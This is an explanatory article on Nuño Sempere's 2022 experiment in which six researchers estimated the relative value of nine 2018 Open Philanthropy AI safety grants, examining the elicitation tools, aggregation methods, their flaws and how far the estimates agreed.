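# Nuño Sempere's relative-value estimates of Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants

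## The nine grants and the question the researchers were asked

Nuño Sempere's *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, published in September 2022, reports a small test of a method for evaluating charitable grants. Six researchers considered nine grants that the American funder Open Philanthropy had made in 2018 to reduce risks from artificial intelligence, and estimated how many times as valuable each had been as the others. Sempere was testing the method and did not evaluate the funder. He thought the method might suit quick first evaluations, but for important decisions he recommended slower work, such as modelling step by step how a grant leads to its effects.

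The post was a project of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a group that encourages people to estimate the value of past and future projects. QURI also develops Squiggle, a language for calculating with probability distributions. Sempere hoped that low-effort estimates of value would bring longtermism, the view that present choices should give heavy weight to effects on the far future, closer to giving practical guidance.

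Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), so the nine grants come from its first full year on its own. On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. In its announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion. It also said it finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less illuminating when the final goal is hard to measure, as with lowering the chance of a global catastrophe, and relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking in those cases. Relative values fall between a ranking and a full cost-effectiveness analysis because they express how much better one grant is than another, without a unit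 such as lives saved.

### The grants

| Grant | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | $1,145,000 | Research by Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar on generative models, for robustness and interpretability |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship, 2018 class | $1,135,000 | Support over five years for seven PhD students in machine learning |
| Ought | $525,000 | General support for a new organisation working on machine learning as an aid to thinking |
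| Oxford University (the GovAI grant) | $429,770 | Allan Dafoe's research on the global politics of advanced AI |
| Wilson Center | $400,000 | AI policy seminars, over two years |
| Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | $159,000 | Scholarships for two early-career AI researchers |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $150,000 | Stipends and guidance for technical people considering a move into AI safety |
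| AI Impacts | $100,000 | General support for work on strategic questions about AI risk |
| Stanford University | $100,000 | Machine learning security research by Dan Boneh and his student Florian Tramer |

The amounts add up to about $4.14 million, and the two largest make up 55% of that. The count of nine treats the Berkeley money as one grant, though Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* shows that it came as two grants over three years. Sempere's figure for the fellowship matches the one in Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, but Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* now gives $1,245,000. Open Philanthropy calls its figure an estimate because future tuition costs and exchange rates were uncertain.

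Three of the grants paid to bring people into the field or keep them there. Open Philanthropy picked its seven fellows from more than 180 applicants. It said the two scholarships were part of an effort to grow technical AI safety by supporting early-career researchers. MIRI, a research organisation concerned with AI risk, planned to help programmers leave their jobs for three to six months of retraining, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

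The Berkeley, Stanford and Ought grants paid for technical work. Ought was new, and it also received a grant from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, according to Good Ventures' *Ought*. Together, the two grants were meant to let Ought hire up to three people.

The remaining grants funded policy and strategy work. The Wilson Center is a non-partisan policy forum, and Open Philanthropy hoped its seminars would inform decisions in Washington and help identify influential experts. The AI Impacts grant renewed earlier support. The GovAI grant's short name comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew around Dafoe's work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy had already funded that work in 2017, when Dafoe was at Yale.

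Sempere wrote that, according to Open Philanthropy's database, these were all the grants above $10,000 that it made in 2018 to reduce AI risk. This is consistent with the grants the funder labelled "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Two other awards under that label were below the threshold. Good Ventures' *GoalsRL* lists $7,500 towards the costs of attending a workshop on goals in reinforcement learning, and Open Philanthropy recommended $6,771 for a workshop on machine learning and computer security.

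The label leaves out a much larger package of awards, though. In July 2018, the month of the GovAI grant, Open Philanthropy also recommended funding the Future of Humanity Institute for work on AI risk, biosecurity and broader strategy, and filed the package under "Global Catastrophic Risks". Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* lists the total, after several later updates, as $12,250,810, nearly three times the nine grants together. Only part of it went to AI, and the entry has no breakdown by field. But one purpose was to attract and keep staff for the institute's Governance of AI program, Dafoe's area. So the nine grants were only part of Open Philanthropy's AI spending that year, and anyone valuing the GovAI grant has to separate its effects from those of the funder's other money.

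### An earlier attempt with research documents

Sempere had tried something similar six months before. *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, published in March 2022, describes an exercise in which six researchers from effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, compared the value of 15 documents. These ranged from a comment on the movement's online forum to Claude Shannon's "The Mathematical Theory of Communication", the founding text of information theory. Each researcher spent one to two hours using a web application that showed two documents at a time, and estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other.

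Sempere had hoped this would produce a shared unit of research value. If the six researchers roughly agreed, their combined judgement could serve as a best guess at the truth. Forecasters could then predict how valuable the group would find a new project, and a funder could pay for it accordingly.

The researchers ranked the documents in fairly similar orders but differed enormously on how much more valuable some were than others. Fin Moorhouse's gap between the most and least valuable document was 5.1 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or roughly 126,000 to one. Gavin Leech's was 12.6, or about four trillion to one. The average was 7.6.

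Individual researchers also gave inconsistent answers. Misha Yagudin rated one document twice as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third twice as valuable as a fourth. Together, these ratios make the first document worth 400 times the fourth, but when Yagudin compared those two directly, he answered 33. Leech took particular care to be consistent, and mostly was, but one of his ratios came to 10 by one route and 50,000 by another.

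Sempere concluded that he should find better ways to elicit and combine such judgements before building any forecasting system on them. He also guessed that funders in the movement are just as inconsistent, though the experiment did not test funders' own decisions. An hour or two is very little time for 15 documents, and he thought more would probably have produced better numbers.

Several features of the grants experiment addressed these problems. Some March participants had been unsure what "value" meant, so Sempere defined it this time. He also let people enter ranges, where the application had accepted only single numbers, and added a group discussion after the first estimates.

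### The participants

The six who valued the grants were Gavin Leech, Misha Yagudin, Ozzie Gooen, Jaime Sevilla, Daniel Filan and one person who chose to stay anonymous. The first four had also taken part in March. Sempere recruited friends and colleagues whose judgement he trusted and who knew something about AI safety. He also wanted people already somewhat familiar with Open Philanthropy's grants, because learning about them from scratch would have taken too long. This was sensible for a pilot, but because all six came from one person's circle, their agreement would count for less than agreement among strangers.

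The whole process took each researcher about two to three hours. The discussion took an hour, and the two rounds of initial estimates, made with different tools, took 20 to 40 minutes. They spent 10 to 30 minutes clarifying the question and refreshing their memory of the grants, which is at most a little over three minutes per grant.

To speed this up, Sempere gave them a briefing he had written on all nine grants. Some participants complained that it contained his opinions, and said they had mostly ignored these and used the links to sources. Others found the opinions useful. In hindsight he thought the briefing was suboptimal because it might have anchored people on his view, though this didn't particularly worry him. The risk matters most when interpreting the final results, since some of the six participants' later agreement may come from starting with the same person's summary.

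### The estimation target

Sempere asked for the "probability distribution of the relative ex-post counterfactual values" of the nine grants. Each part of that phrase changes what a good answer would be.

*Relative* means that the researchers answered in ratios, judging how many times as valuable one grant was as another. The ratios would be the same if all nine grants had been superb or if all nine had been nearly useless, so they don't measure whether any of them was worth making. They compare the grants' total value, and comparing value per dollar requires adjusting for the costs, which are known. For example, if a researcher judged the fellowship twice as valuable as the AI Impacts grant, the AI Impacts grant would still be five to six times as valuable per dollar, because the fellowship cost more than 11 times as much.

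A *probability distribution* is a range of possible answers with a likelihood attached to each. Participants could type "1 to 10", for example, to give a 90% chance that the true ratio lay between 1 and 10, with a 5% chance on each side. The software converted this 90% interval into a lognormal distribution, a skewed distribution of positive numbers whose logarithm follows a bell curve. The median, or middle value, of a lognormal is the square root of the two ends multiplied together, here about 3.2. The mean is higher, about 4.0, because the long upper tail pulls it up. The gap grows with wider ranges. "1 to 1000" has a median of about 32 and a mean of about 287, so a table of means can look very different from a table of medians. A lognormal also excludes negative numbers, which is a problem for a grant that might have done harm.

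An *ex-post* estimate uses what people know after the event. Sempere preferred it to reconstructing what each grant had been worth in expectation in 2018, which he considered more complicated and open to hindsight bias. By 2022 there was at least some information about how the grants had gone. A good bet that happened to fail scores low under this approach, and vice versa, so the estimates are about how the grants turned out and are only indirect evidence of how well Open Philanthropy chose given what it knew at the time.

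The *counterfactual value* of a grant is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. Sempere considered one alternative, the Shapley value, but dismissed estimating it as "a headache". The Shapley value divides the credit for a joint result among the contributors by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could have joined. If a project worth 100 units needs both of its two donors, each donor's counterfactual value is 100, so the credit adds up to 200 units for 100 units of good. The Shapley value gives each donor 50. Ought's expansion had two funders, so the choice of measure could matter in practice.

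Finally, the question concerned the value of the *grants*, as distinct from the projects they paid for. If another foundation would have financed the Wilson Center's seminars had Open Philanthropy declined, the grant added almost nothing to them, however valuable they were. It might still have had value in other ways, and Sempere mentions influence for the funder and the seeding of a field. Open Philanthropy sometimes reasoned this way itself. One reason it gave for the Stanford gift was that more funding for neighbouring areas would nudge the field in a direction it favoured. All this is difficult for an outside estimator, who has to guess what other donors would have done four years earlier.

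Sempere admitted to two gaps in the instructions. One concerns the cost of capital, meaning the good that the same money could have done elsewhere. He intended participants to ignore it, so that a grant with no effect on the world would score zero. But he was not very explicit about this, and a participant who counted the lost opportunity would give the same grant a negative score. A negative score might therefore mean that a researcher thought a grant was harmful or merely wasteful.

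He also could not remember making clear whether he wanted values or *expected* values, which are averages over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Someone might believe that a line of research has a one-in-ten chance of being worth 100 units and is otherwise worth nothing. They could report that belief as a distribution of values, with 90% of the weight at zero and 10% at 100, or as a range around the expected value of 10, such as "8 to 12" if they were fairly confident of the odds. Sempere found the participants' intervals surprisingly narrow for such uncertain matters, and suspected that some participants had estimated expected values.

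## How comparisons were turned into numbers

Working individually, the researchers first valued the nine grants using two tools. The utility function extractor is the web application from the March exercise, which turns pairwise comparisons into one scale of value. The hierarchical tree sorts the grants into categories, compares the grants within each category, and then compares the categories with a common reference. Five researchers used both tools and one used only the extractor. Sempere showed each of the five their two sets of results and asked for a best guess.

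### The utility function extractor

Nine grants make 36 possible pairs, but the extractor has the user compare only some of them. It picks the pairs by merge sort, a standard sorting method. Merge sort splits the list in half repeatedly until each piece holds one grant. It then merges the pieces in order of value, two at a time, by having the user compare the lowest remaining grant in each. Sorting nine grants this way takes at most 21 comparisons. Merge sort skips any comparison whose result follows from earlier answers, so the user can't end up ranking A above B, B above C and C above A.

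For each pair, the participant enters a range, such as "100 to 1000", for how many times as valuable the first grant is as the second. The software stores a single average alongside the range. If the average is above 1, the first grant ranks higher.

Sempere describes the rest of the calculation in *Utility Tools*, his documentation for the code. Once the grants are ranked, the program finds every monotonic path between two of them, meaning a chain of compared pairs that only climbs or only descends the ranking. It multiplies the ratios along each path to estimate how the two grants at the ends compare. There are usually several paths, so it then has to combine several estimates.

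A data file that Sempere published with the code shows what this involves. The file bears the label "Jaime's estimates", so it presumably holds Jaime Sevilla's answers. It has 20 comparisons, each with a range, a stored average and a short reason. Sevilla put the GovAI grant far above the one to Ought, for example, because "GovAI is doing cool stuff, Ought not so much". There are four monotonic paths between those two grants:

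| Path from Ought to GovAI | Stored averages multiplied | GovAI's value as a multiple of Ought's | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 404 | 404 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Through AI Impacts | 109 × 39.7 | 4,340 | 1,550 to 12,900 |
| Through the fellowship | 248 × 32.9 | 8,140 | 2,900 to 34,500 |
| Through AI Impacts and the fellowship | 109 × 13.8 × 32.9 | 49,700 | 18,200 to 110,000 |

The intervals for the three indirect paths follow from Sevilla's ranges if the errors in each step are independent. None of them overlaps the direct answer. The highest estimate is 123 times the lowest, but the top of Sevilla's direct range was only ten times the bottom. His range therefore greatly understated how much his answer depended on how the question was asked. Sempere's March exercise had the same problem.

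### Combining the paths

Sempere's post describes combining estimates with the geometric mean. For four numbers, this is the fourth root of their product, which amounts to averaging their logarithms. It suits ratios because "ten times as valuable" and "a tenth as valuable" cancel out. The geometric mean of the estimates from the four paths above is about 5,160.

An early version of the published code instead builds an equal-weight mixture, which amounts to picking one of the paths at random and then drawing a value from that path's distribution. The mixture keeps the disagreement between paths as a wide spread. For the same four paths, its 90% interval runs from roughly 200 to 70,000. Its mean is about 17,800, more than three times the geometric mean, because the largest path dominates an ordinary average. Neither method is a mistake in itself. The geometric mean gives a central value among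 conflicting answers, while the mixture reflects the possibility that any one of them might be right.

Both treat the paths as if they were separate pieces of evidence, which they are not. Sevilla's comparison of Ought with AI Impacts enters two of the four paths, and so does his comparison of the fellowship with GovAI. His direct answer enters only one. Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, proposed a regression that avoids this double counting. It starts from the fact that the logarithm of a ratio is a difference:

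log(reported ratio of A to B) = log(value of A) − log(value of B) + error

Least squares then finds the set of values that best fits all the answers, counting each answer once. It gives GovAI a value about 1,550 times Ought's when fitted to the six stored averages that link Ought, AI Impacts, the fellowship and GovAI. The path average from the same answers is more than three times as high.

The regression also measures how inconsistent a person is by the typical size of the errors. When Moss applied it to the March data on research documents, five of the six researchers scored between 0.86 and 1.04, meaning a typical answer was off by a factor of about two and a half. Gavin Leech scored 2.22, or a factor of about nine, even though Sempere had considered him the most consistent. Most of the difference came from a few outlying answers, and Leech's score fell to 0.87 after Moss removed four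 of them. Moss advised participants not to try to be consistent, because adjusting each answer to fit the previous ones makes the results depend on the order of the questions. He also saw little statistical reason to keep comparisons from forming cycles.

### How skewed ranges changed the ranking

Sevilla's top two grants were GovAI and the scholarships for Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, and their order depends on whether one uses the median or the mean. He entered "0.01 to 10" for the value of the scholarships relative to GovAI. The median of that range is 0.32, which makes GovAI about three times as valuable, but the mean is 2.87. The extractor used the mean and put the scholarships first, although Sevilla's range gave them only about a 29% chance of being worth more than GovAI.

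The same range, reversed to give GovAI's value relative to the scholarships, is "0.1 to 100", with a mean of about 29. So each grant is worth more than the other "on average" when the other is used as the unit. Medians don't have this problem, because the median of a reversed lognormal ratio is one divided by the original median.

Storing the average instead of the median affected other comparisons too. Sevilla gave "0.1 to 10" for the Berkeley grant relative to the Wilson Center's, commenting that they had "similar value from the outside". The median of that range is 1, but the extractor stored the average, 2.66, in Berkeley's favour. For Ought relative to MIRI he entered "0.1 to 5", explaining that he valued MIRI's potential new hire more than Ought's research. The median, 0.71, is consistent with his explanation, but the stored average was 1.43, so the extractor ranked Ought higher.

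Even the stored averages depended on how a range was written. Sevilla's file has "100 to 1000" for GovAI relative to Ought, stored as 404. For the fellowship relative to Ought, it has one divided by "0.001 to 0.01", which describes the same distribution but is stored as 248. The figures differ because the software took the mean of "0.001 to 0.01" and then inverted it, which does not give the mean of the inverted distribution.

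The scholarships rank first on little evidence. They appear in only two of the 20 comparisons, while the fellowship appears in seven. One of those two is with AI Impacts. The stored averages make the scholarships 2.5 times as valuable as AI Impacts and GovAI 39.7 times as valuable as AI Impacts, so a route through AI Impacts would make the scholarships worth only about 0.06 of the GovAI grant. The monotonic rule excludes that route because it goes down from GovAI to AI Impacts and then up to the scholarships.

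Sempere introduced the rule to save computing time, but the early version of the code did not apply it properly. For the Stanford grant, its output lists 102 paths, which matches the number of monotonic paths in Sevilla's file if Stanford's comparison with itself counts as one. For the scholarships, the same count should be 83, but the program used 5,243. The code appears to have tracked its position when moving down the ranking but not when moving up, so paths to the higher grants could reverse direction. If Sempere ran the same version on the other participants' answers, their results have the same flaw.

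The final numbers are also hard to interpret because they combine ratios to different grants. The program took each of the nine grants in turn as the reference point and pooled all the resulting ratios. For the scholarships, this mixed a ratio of about three to GovAI with ratios to the Stanford grant that reach tens of millions. The pooled mean was 1.48 million, with a 90% interval from 8.4 to 330,071. The mean lies above the interval because a small share of the values is enormous, so it is a poor guide to the typical value. GovAI ranked lower by mean, at about 786,000, but higher at both ends of its interval, which ran from 114 to 960,251.

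### Negative values

Sempere had not considered that some grants might receive negative values, and wrote that this "wrought havoc" on the combined distributions. The worst cases were grants with both positive and negative estimates. The geometric mean of 4 and −9, for example, would be the square root of −36, which is not a real number. Two negative estimates are more misleading, because −4 and −9 multiply to 36 and give a geometric mean of 6, so a grant that both estimates judged harmful would appear beneficial.

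A mixture avoids this step because it can include both positive and negative values. But ratios don't make sense for negative values. A grant worth −10 is "ten times as valuable" as one worth −1, although it is worse. If the reference grant might be worth slightly more or slightly less than zero, the ratio of any other grant to it can be hugely positive or hugely negative. One participant, who had tried simple Squiggle calculations for such cases, later commented that this part of the elicitation was really poor and that the calculations clearly hadn't been very accurate.

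To fix this, participants could give each grant a value on a common scale, where zero and negative numbers have a clear meaning, and the software could derive the comparisons from those values. Changing the average alone would not be enough. The hierarchical tree is a partial step towards a common scale.

### The hierarchical tree

For the tree, participants filled in an online notebook that sorted the grants into five categories:

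- **Abstract AI alignment research:** the Cohen and Krasheninnikov scholarships and MIRI's retraining programme.
- **Prosaic AI alignment research**, which aims to align systems built with existing techniques: Ought and Stanford.
- **AI governance:** GovAI.
- **Influence-seeking interventions:** Berkeley, the fellowship and the Wilson Center.
- **Clarity-seeking interventions:** AI Impacts.

One grant in each category was the reference, with a value of 1, and participants gave ranges for the others relative to it. They then compared each category's reference grant with one year of Paul Christiano's work. The notebook already contained numbers, but these may have been placeholders.

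Multiplying the estimates from the two steps puts a grant on the common scale. Suppose someone thinks a grant was worth 0.5 to 2 times its category's reference, and that the reference was worth 0.01 to 0.1 years of Christiano's work. The grant's median value is about 0.03 years, with a 90% interval of roughly 0.008 to 0.12. Multiplying the ends of the ranges would give 0.005 to 0.2, which is too wide because the two estimates are unlikely to both be at the low end or both at the high end.

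The tree can also give the grants' values in an absolute unit. Sempere asked some participants how much a year of Christiano's work reduced existential risk, and one answered 0.03%, or three basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). In the example above, the median grant would then reduce existential risk by about a tenth of a basis point. A bad guess about how much Christiano's work reduced risk wouldn't change the grants' values relative to one another.

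The tree needs only nine ranges, four within categories and five between them, compared with 20 in Sevilla's file. One participant still called the tree painful to fill in. Some of the comparisons are difficult, such as comparing a grant for policy seminars with one for PhD fellowships. Comparing a research grant with a year of one person's work also requires judging how good that person is.

A tree also has exactly one route between any two grants, so its comparisons cannot contradict each other. This makes the arithmetic easy but hides inconsistency in a participant's judgments. Sempere had favoured pairwise comparisons in the extractor partly because they reveal such inconsistencies. An error high in the tree affects everything below it. For example, a participant who misjudged the reference for the influence-seeking category would misjudge all three of its grants by the same factor, and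 those grants account for about 65% of the money.

### Agreement between the two methods

Five people each valued the same nine grants with both tools, which gives 45 pairs of estimates. Sempere checked whether the two 90% intervals in each pair overlapped. Intervals of 10 to 100 and 500 to 1,000, for example, do not. He was very surprised by how often the intervals did not overlap, and wrote in the heading of his discussion that the estimates "did not tend to overlap".

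His spreadsheet gives a somewhat better picture than the heading. The intervals overlapped in 26 cases and failed to in 19, so they overlapped more often than not. The failures were uneven:

| Researcher | Grants with no overlap, out of nine |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 |

The Stanford grant did worst, with no overlap for four of the five researchers. No other grant failed for more than three.

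Still, 19 failures in 45 is a poor result, because overlap is an easy test. Two intervals pass if they share a single point, and very wide ranges pass easily. If both intervals expressed the same person's settled opinion, they should overlap almost every time. Some of the mismatch may come from the software's trouble with negative values and the way the early code pooled ratios. But better code would not remove the problem, because Sevilla's answers about Ought and GovAI conflict before any software combines them.

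Sempere put off the group discussion partly because of the mismatch, and recalled holding the session about a month after the first estimates. He said he would keep the stages closer together next time.

### Ranges or single numbers

One commenter on the post argued that Sempere should have asked for point estimates of each grant's expected value, because ranges made the work slower and more error-prone for the researchers, the analyst and readers. The commenter had mostly looked at the point estimates anyway, and thought it unclear what the ranges represented. If value means a reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe, a range of values is a probability distribution over a probability. The instructions also didn't specify whether to report values or expected values, so two people with identical beliefs could submit very different ranges.

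Sempere replied that either reading could be right, depending on what one wanted to know. He defended distributions because they can reveal disagreements that single numbers hide, help identify which assumptions matter and how valuable further information would be, and change the final answer. He accepted that they take time to learn and that point estimates might have been better for this analysis, but he thought longtermists should aim for estimates that express uncertainty.

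The commenter then suggested a compromise. Before making a future grant, the funder would ask for a distribution over the point estimate that evaluators will give once the results are in. Such a distribution has a clear meaning and shows how much the funder stands to learn. Sempere answered that this could also work if the later estimate were a distribution, by measuring how far apart the two distributions were.

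For this experiment, the commenter had the stronger argument. The ranges were supposed to record how unsure people were, but in Sevilla's file they badly understated it. They also caused the reversals between means and medians. Moss doubted that asking for distributions was worth the effort, since the disagreement among a person's answers already measures their uncertainty. That measure comes from their answers to several related questions, so it doesn't rely on their ability to judge their own confidence.

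One of the six researchers came away sceptical of pairwise comparison itself. This participant was very surprised by the totals the software produced from their own answers, and had no good intuition for how several lognormal distributions would compare once combined. They also estimated all the grants together, first with point estimates and then with ranges in Squiggle, but the two sets of numbers didn't match well either. They suspected that the lognormal's long upper tail was the cause. They thought the researchers' later agreement came mostly from common sense and from people moving points between grants, and owed little to the pairwise method.

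## Which grants scored high and low, and how far the researchers agreed

Sempere's reported results came from two further steps. First, the five researchers who had used both tools gave their best guesses, which took each of them 5 to 30 minutes, and Sempere rescaled each person's guesses to add up to 100. The group later met for an hour and discussed the grants one by one, explaining their views where they disagreed. All six then made new estimates by dividing about 100 points among the nine grants. Some found this easier and less painful than comparing pairs.

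### The ranking

Many of the researchers gave most of the points to a single grant. Sempere compared the pattern to the 80/20 rule, under which a fifth of the items account for four-fifths of the total, though he thought the estimates were a bit less concentrated than that. Most of the researchers considered the group of grants at the bottom close to worthless. They disagreed about how much harm grants might have done.

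Sempere published the full results as images, and the only first guess he gives in the text is Researcher 4's. Researcher 4 gave the GovAI grant 71 points and the Cohen and Krasheninnikov scholarships 21.2, which makes GovAI 3.3 times as valuable. Those two grants held 92% of the value, a more lopsided split than the 80/20 rule, and the other seven shared the remaining 7.8 points.

Jaime Sevilla's answers in the utility function extractor give a complete order, though they date from before the discussion. From most to least valuable, his order was:

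1. The scholarships
2. GovAI
3. The Open Phil AI Fellowship
4. AI Impacts
5. Ought
6. MIRI
7. Berkeley
8. The Wilson Center
9. Stanford

Some adjacent grants on this list would have swapped places if the software had used medians, but other gaps are too large for the order to change. For example, Sevilla valued the AI Impacts grant at 50 to 200 times the Ought grant. The Berkeley grant, the most expensive of the nine, came seventh.

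He commented that GovAI's work was more directly relevant than the fellows' and that its grant had made more of a difference. He also wrote that Cohen's work "seems harder to replace" than GovAI's, and that the Stanford project did not seem to have led to anything substantial. Sevilla and Researcher 4 had the same top two, but they could be the same person, because Sempere identified the researchers only by number.

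### Value per dollar

The researchers judged each grant's total value, so an expensive grant had an advantage. Dividing Researcher 4's points by the cost removes it:

| Grant | Share of the money | Share of the value | Points per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 10.4% | 71% | 165 |
| Cohen and Krasheninnikov | 3.8% | 21.2% | 133 |
| The other seven together | 85.8% | 7.8% | 2.2 |

GovAI's 3.3-fold lead over the scholarships shrinks to about 1.2-fold. Together, these two grants made up 14% of the money, and each dollar in them still produced about 70 times as much value as a dollar in the other seven.

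Researcher 4's full scores for those seven grants would not change the top two, as long as none was negative. If a $100,000 grant, the smallest size among the seven, had received all 7.8 remaining points, it would have scored 78 points per $1 million, still well below the scholarships.

These estimates are one person's guesses, made in half an hour at most. Sevilla's answers about a single pair of grants differed by a factor of more than 100, so the 1.2-fold lead is much too small to mean anything. The 70-fold gap is harder to dismiss as noise, but it could still come from a mistaken view of what GovAI achieved.

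### Agreement on the GovAI grant

Sempere described the final estimates as "fairly concordant". As an example, he listed the six researchers' ranges for the GovAI grant and noted that they all overlap. The table matches these ranges to Researchers 1 to 6 on the assumption that he listed them in that order. The last column gives the middle of each range, calculated as if the distribution were lognormal. Researcher 3's range includes negative values, so its middle is the simple midpoint. The middles are approximate because, as Sempere warned, not all the distributions were lognormal.

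| Researcher | Range for GovAI, in points | Approximate middle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 1,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 48 to 90 | 66 |
| 3 | −16 to 54 | 19 |
| 4 | 41 to 124 | 71 |
| 5 | 23 to 233 (an 80% range) | 73 |
| 6 | 20 to 180 | 60 |

Four of the six estimates for GovAI have middle values between 60 and 73, so those researchers agreed that it deserved most of the points. The other two fit less well. Researcher 1's range is so wide that it would overlap with almost any positive estimate, so its overlap with the others is not evidence of agreement.

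Researcher 2's and Researcher 3's ranges for GovAI overlap only between 48 points, the bottom of Researcher 2's range, and 54 points, the top of Researcher 3's. Researcher 2 gave GovAI a 95% chance of being worth at least 48 points. If Researcher 3's distribution is a bell curve, Researcher 3 gave that outcome about a 9% chance, and gave a negative value about a 19% chance. The two disagreed substantially about the group's favourite grant, even though their ranges passed the overlap test.

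Sempere thought the ranges were generally too narrow, since many spanned only a factor of ten. Researcher 2's range spanned less than a factor of two. One participant recalled that their main disagreement with the others was that some ranges seemed much too narrow.

Dividing 100 points also makes researchers appear to agree more than they do about the less valuable grants. Suppose one researcher gives the Stanford grant 2 points, another gives it 0.02, and both give some other grant 70. Both seem to consider the Stanford grant nearly worthless, but they differ by a factor of 100 on the ratio between the two grants, which is what relative values were supposed to capture.

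It is also hard to tell how much the discussion changed the estimates. Sempere's table of first guesses contains means and his table of final estimates contains medians, because participants supplied different figures in the two rounds, which he called a "methodological accident". For a lognormal range of 0.1 to 1,000, the median is 10 and the mean is about 500, so an unchanged estimate could look like a large revision. If the order of the ranges is right, Researcher 4's estimate hardly changed, with a first guess of 71 and a final range centred on about 71.

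### Errors in the fellowship results

A reader of the post noticed that the fellowship row of the final table gave Researcher 3's range as 250 to 320 but the median as 35. The median of any distribution lies inside its central 90%, so Sempere's warning about the shape of the distributions doesn't explain the mismatch. The 250 may be a typo for 25, which would put 35 inside the range, but this is only a guess.

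The other error was in the group's combined range, which started at −73. Pooling six people's distributions should not produce a lower end so far below the lowest individual one, which was −2.4. The fellowship received 27% of the money, so these errors affect one of the most important rows in the table.

If Researcher 3's median of 35 for the fellowship is correct, this person valued it above GovAI, whose range had a midpoint of 19. The group's preference for GovAI was therefore probably not unanimous.

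### Explanations for the agreement

Sempere offered two explanations for why the estimates clustered. The discussion may have given everyone the same information, leading them rationally to similar views, or they may have conformed because of social pressure and groupthink. He added that deference can improve a group's estimates if everyone defers to the person who knows most about each grant.

Sempere considered the convergence "a weak and positive signal of accuracy" and cited Aumann's agreement theorem. Under this theorem, two perfectly rational people with the same starting assumptions and common knowledge of each other's current probabilities cannot continue to disagree. Persistent disagreement would therefore have been a bad sign. But agreement doesn't show that people are reasoning well, because they would also agree if they all copied the most confident speaker.

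Researcher 2 missed the discussion and only read the notes, but gave a GovAI estimate close to those of Researchers 4, 5 and 6. This is weak evidence for the first explanation. Reading notes involves less social pressure than an hour's conversation, but notes can also reveal what everyone else thought.

Some of the agreement about the grants probably existed before the researchers discussed them, since they had also tended to agree in the March exercise on research documents. Moss measured agreement in that exercise with a version of Lin's concordance coefficient, where 1 means perfect agreement. The six researchers scored 0.70 without any group discussion. The four who returned for the grants experiment had agreed more closely, averaging 0.79 across their six pairings. Fin Moorhouse, who had agreed least with the rest, did not return. Moss's coefficient would be a better test of agreement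 than overlapping ranges, because a very wide range would not count as agreement.

Sempere's briefing may have anchored the researchers on his own opinions of the grants. He argued that this might not matter if the results were accurate, just as nobody minds when forecasters anchor on a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Eli Lifland, who had commented on a draft of the post, disagreed. He would want forecasters to find their own base rate rather than anchor on one he had given them. He also pointed out that Sempere naturally considered the anchor accurate, since the opinions were his.

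Lifland was right about this. Agreement among six people is useful because each might catch the others' mistakes, and a shared starting point makes that less likely. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, for example, averaging all six estimates would be only about as accurate as averaging 1.7 independent ones. The true correlation is unknown, but the briefing, the discussion and the choice of participants would all have raised it.

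Sempere suggested giving participants a purely factual briefing first and showing them a separate document of opinions only after they had made their own estimates. He also suggested checking the results by having a separate group, or one person with good judgement, value the same grants independently. This check would be more informative than the change to the briefing, provided the new group came from outside Sempere's circle.

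### What became of the grantees

One could also check the ranking against what the grantees did after receiving the money, but this gives little evidence of what they would have done without it.

In January 2019, six months after Open Philanthropy's July 2018 grant, GovAI published a report on American attitudes to AI, based on a survey of 2,000 adults (Center for the Governance of AI, 2019). The grant may have helped pay for the analysis and writing, but it could not have caused the survey, which ran from 6 to 14 June 2018, before the award.

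Allan Dafoe's career is similarly hard to credit to the 2018 GovAI grant. By the time of the experiment he was head of long-term strategy and governance at the AI company DeepMind, which Sempere considered a promising sign of GovAI's influence. But Open Philanthropy had already supported Dafoe in 2017, and the much larger package for the Future of Humanity Institute came in the same month as the 2018 grant. With that money, his work might well have continued without this $429,770, which weakens Sevilla's view that the grant had made an unusually large difference.

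Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* cites GovAI as an example of field-building, meaning efforts to find and support capable people who want advanced AI to benefit everyone. If field-building was GovAI's main contribution, its publications are a poor measure of its value. A better measure would be how many people entered AI governance because of GovAI, and what they would have done otherwise.

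The Wilson Center's seminars ranked near the bottom of Sevilla's list. He believed the seminars had stopped, and he tentatively concluded that they had not been a great success. But Open Philanthropy had renewed its support with $368,440 over two more years, and said it still believed the seminars could inform decisions in Washington. It evidently did not regard the first grant as a failure. But the renewal also reflects its hopes for the next grant, so it doesn't prove that the first one succeeded.

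Ought also did better with funders than with Sevilla, who valued it far below GovAI. According to Open Philanthropy, Ought received another $1 million in 2019 and $1,593,333 in 2020, together about five times the 2018 grant. The grant's investigator had said he would lean strongly towards renewal if Ought's research impressed Open Philanthropy and its technical advisors, so the later grants suggest that it did. But their approval is not an independent check, because one of those advisors, Paul Christiano, had funded Ought himself, and his enthusiasm was part of the original case for the grant.

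Ought might have managed without the 2018 grant, though probably with fewer staff. It had Christiano's money, a place in a Stanford start-up programme and an affiliation with a Stanford researcher that Open Philanthropy expected to attract funding. The grant's main effect may have been to let Ought hire sooner.

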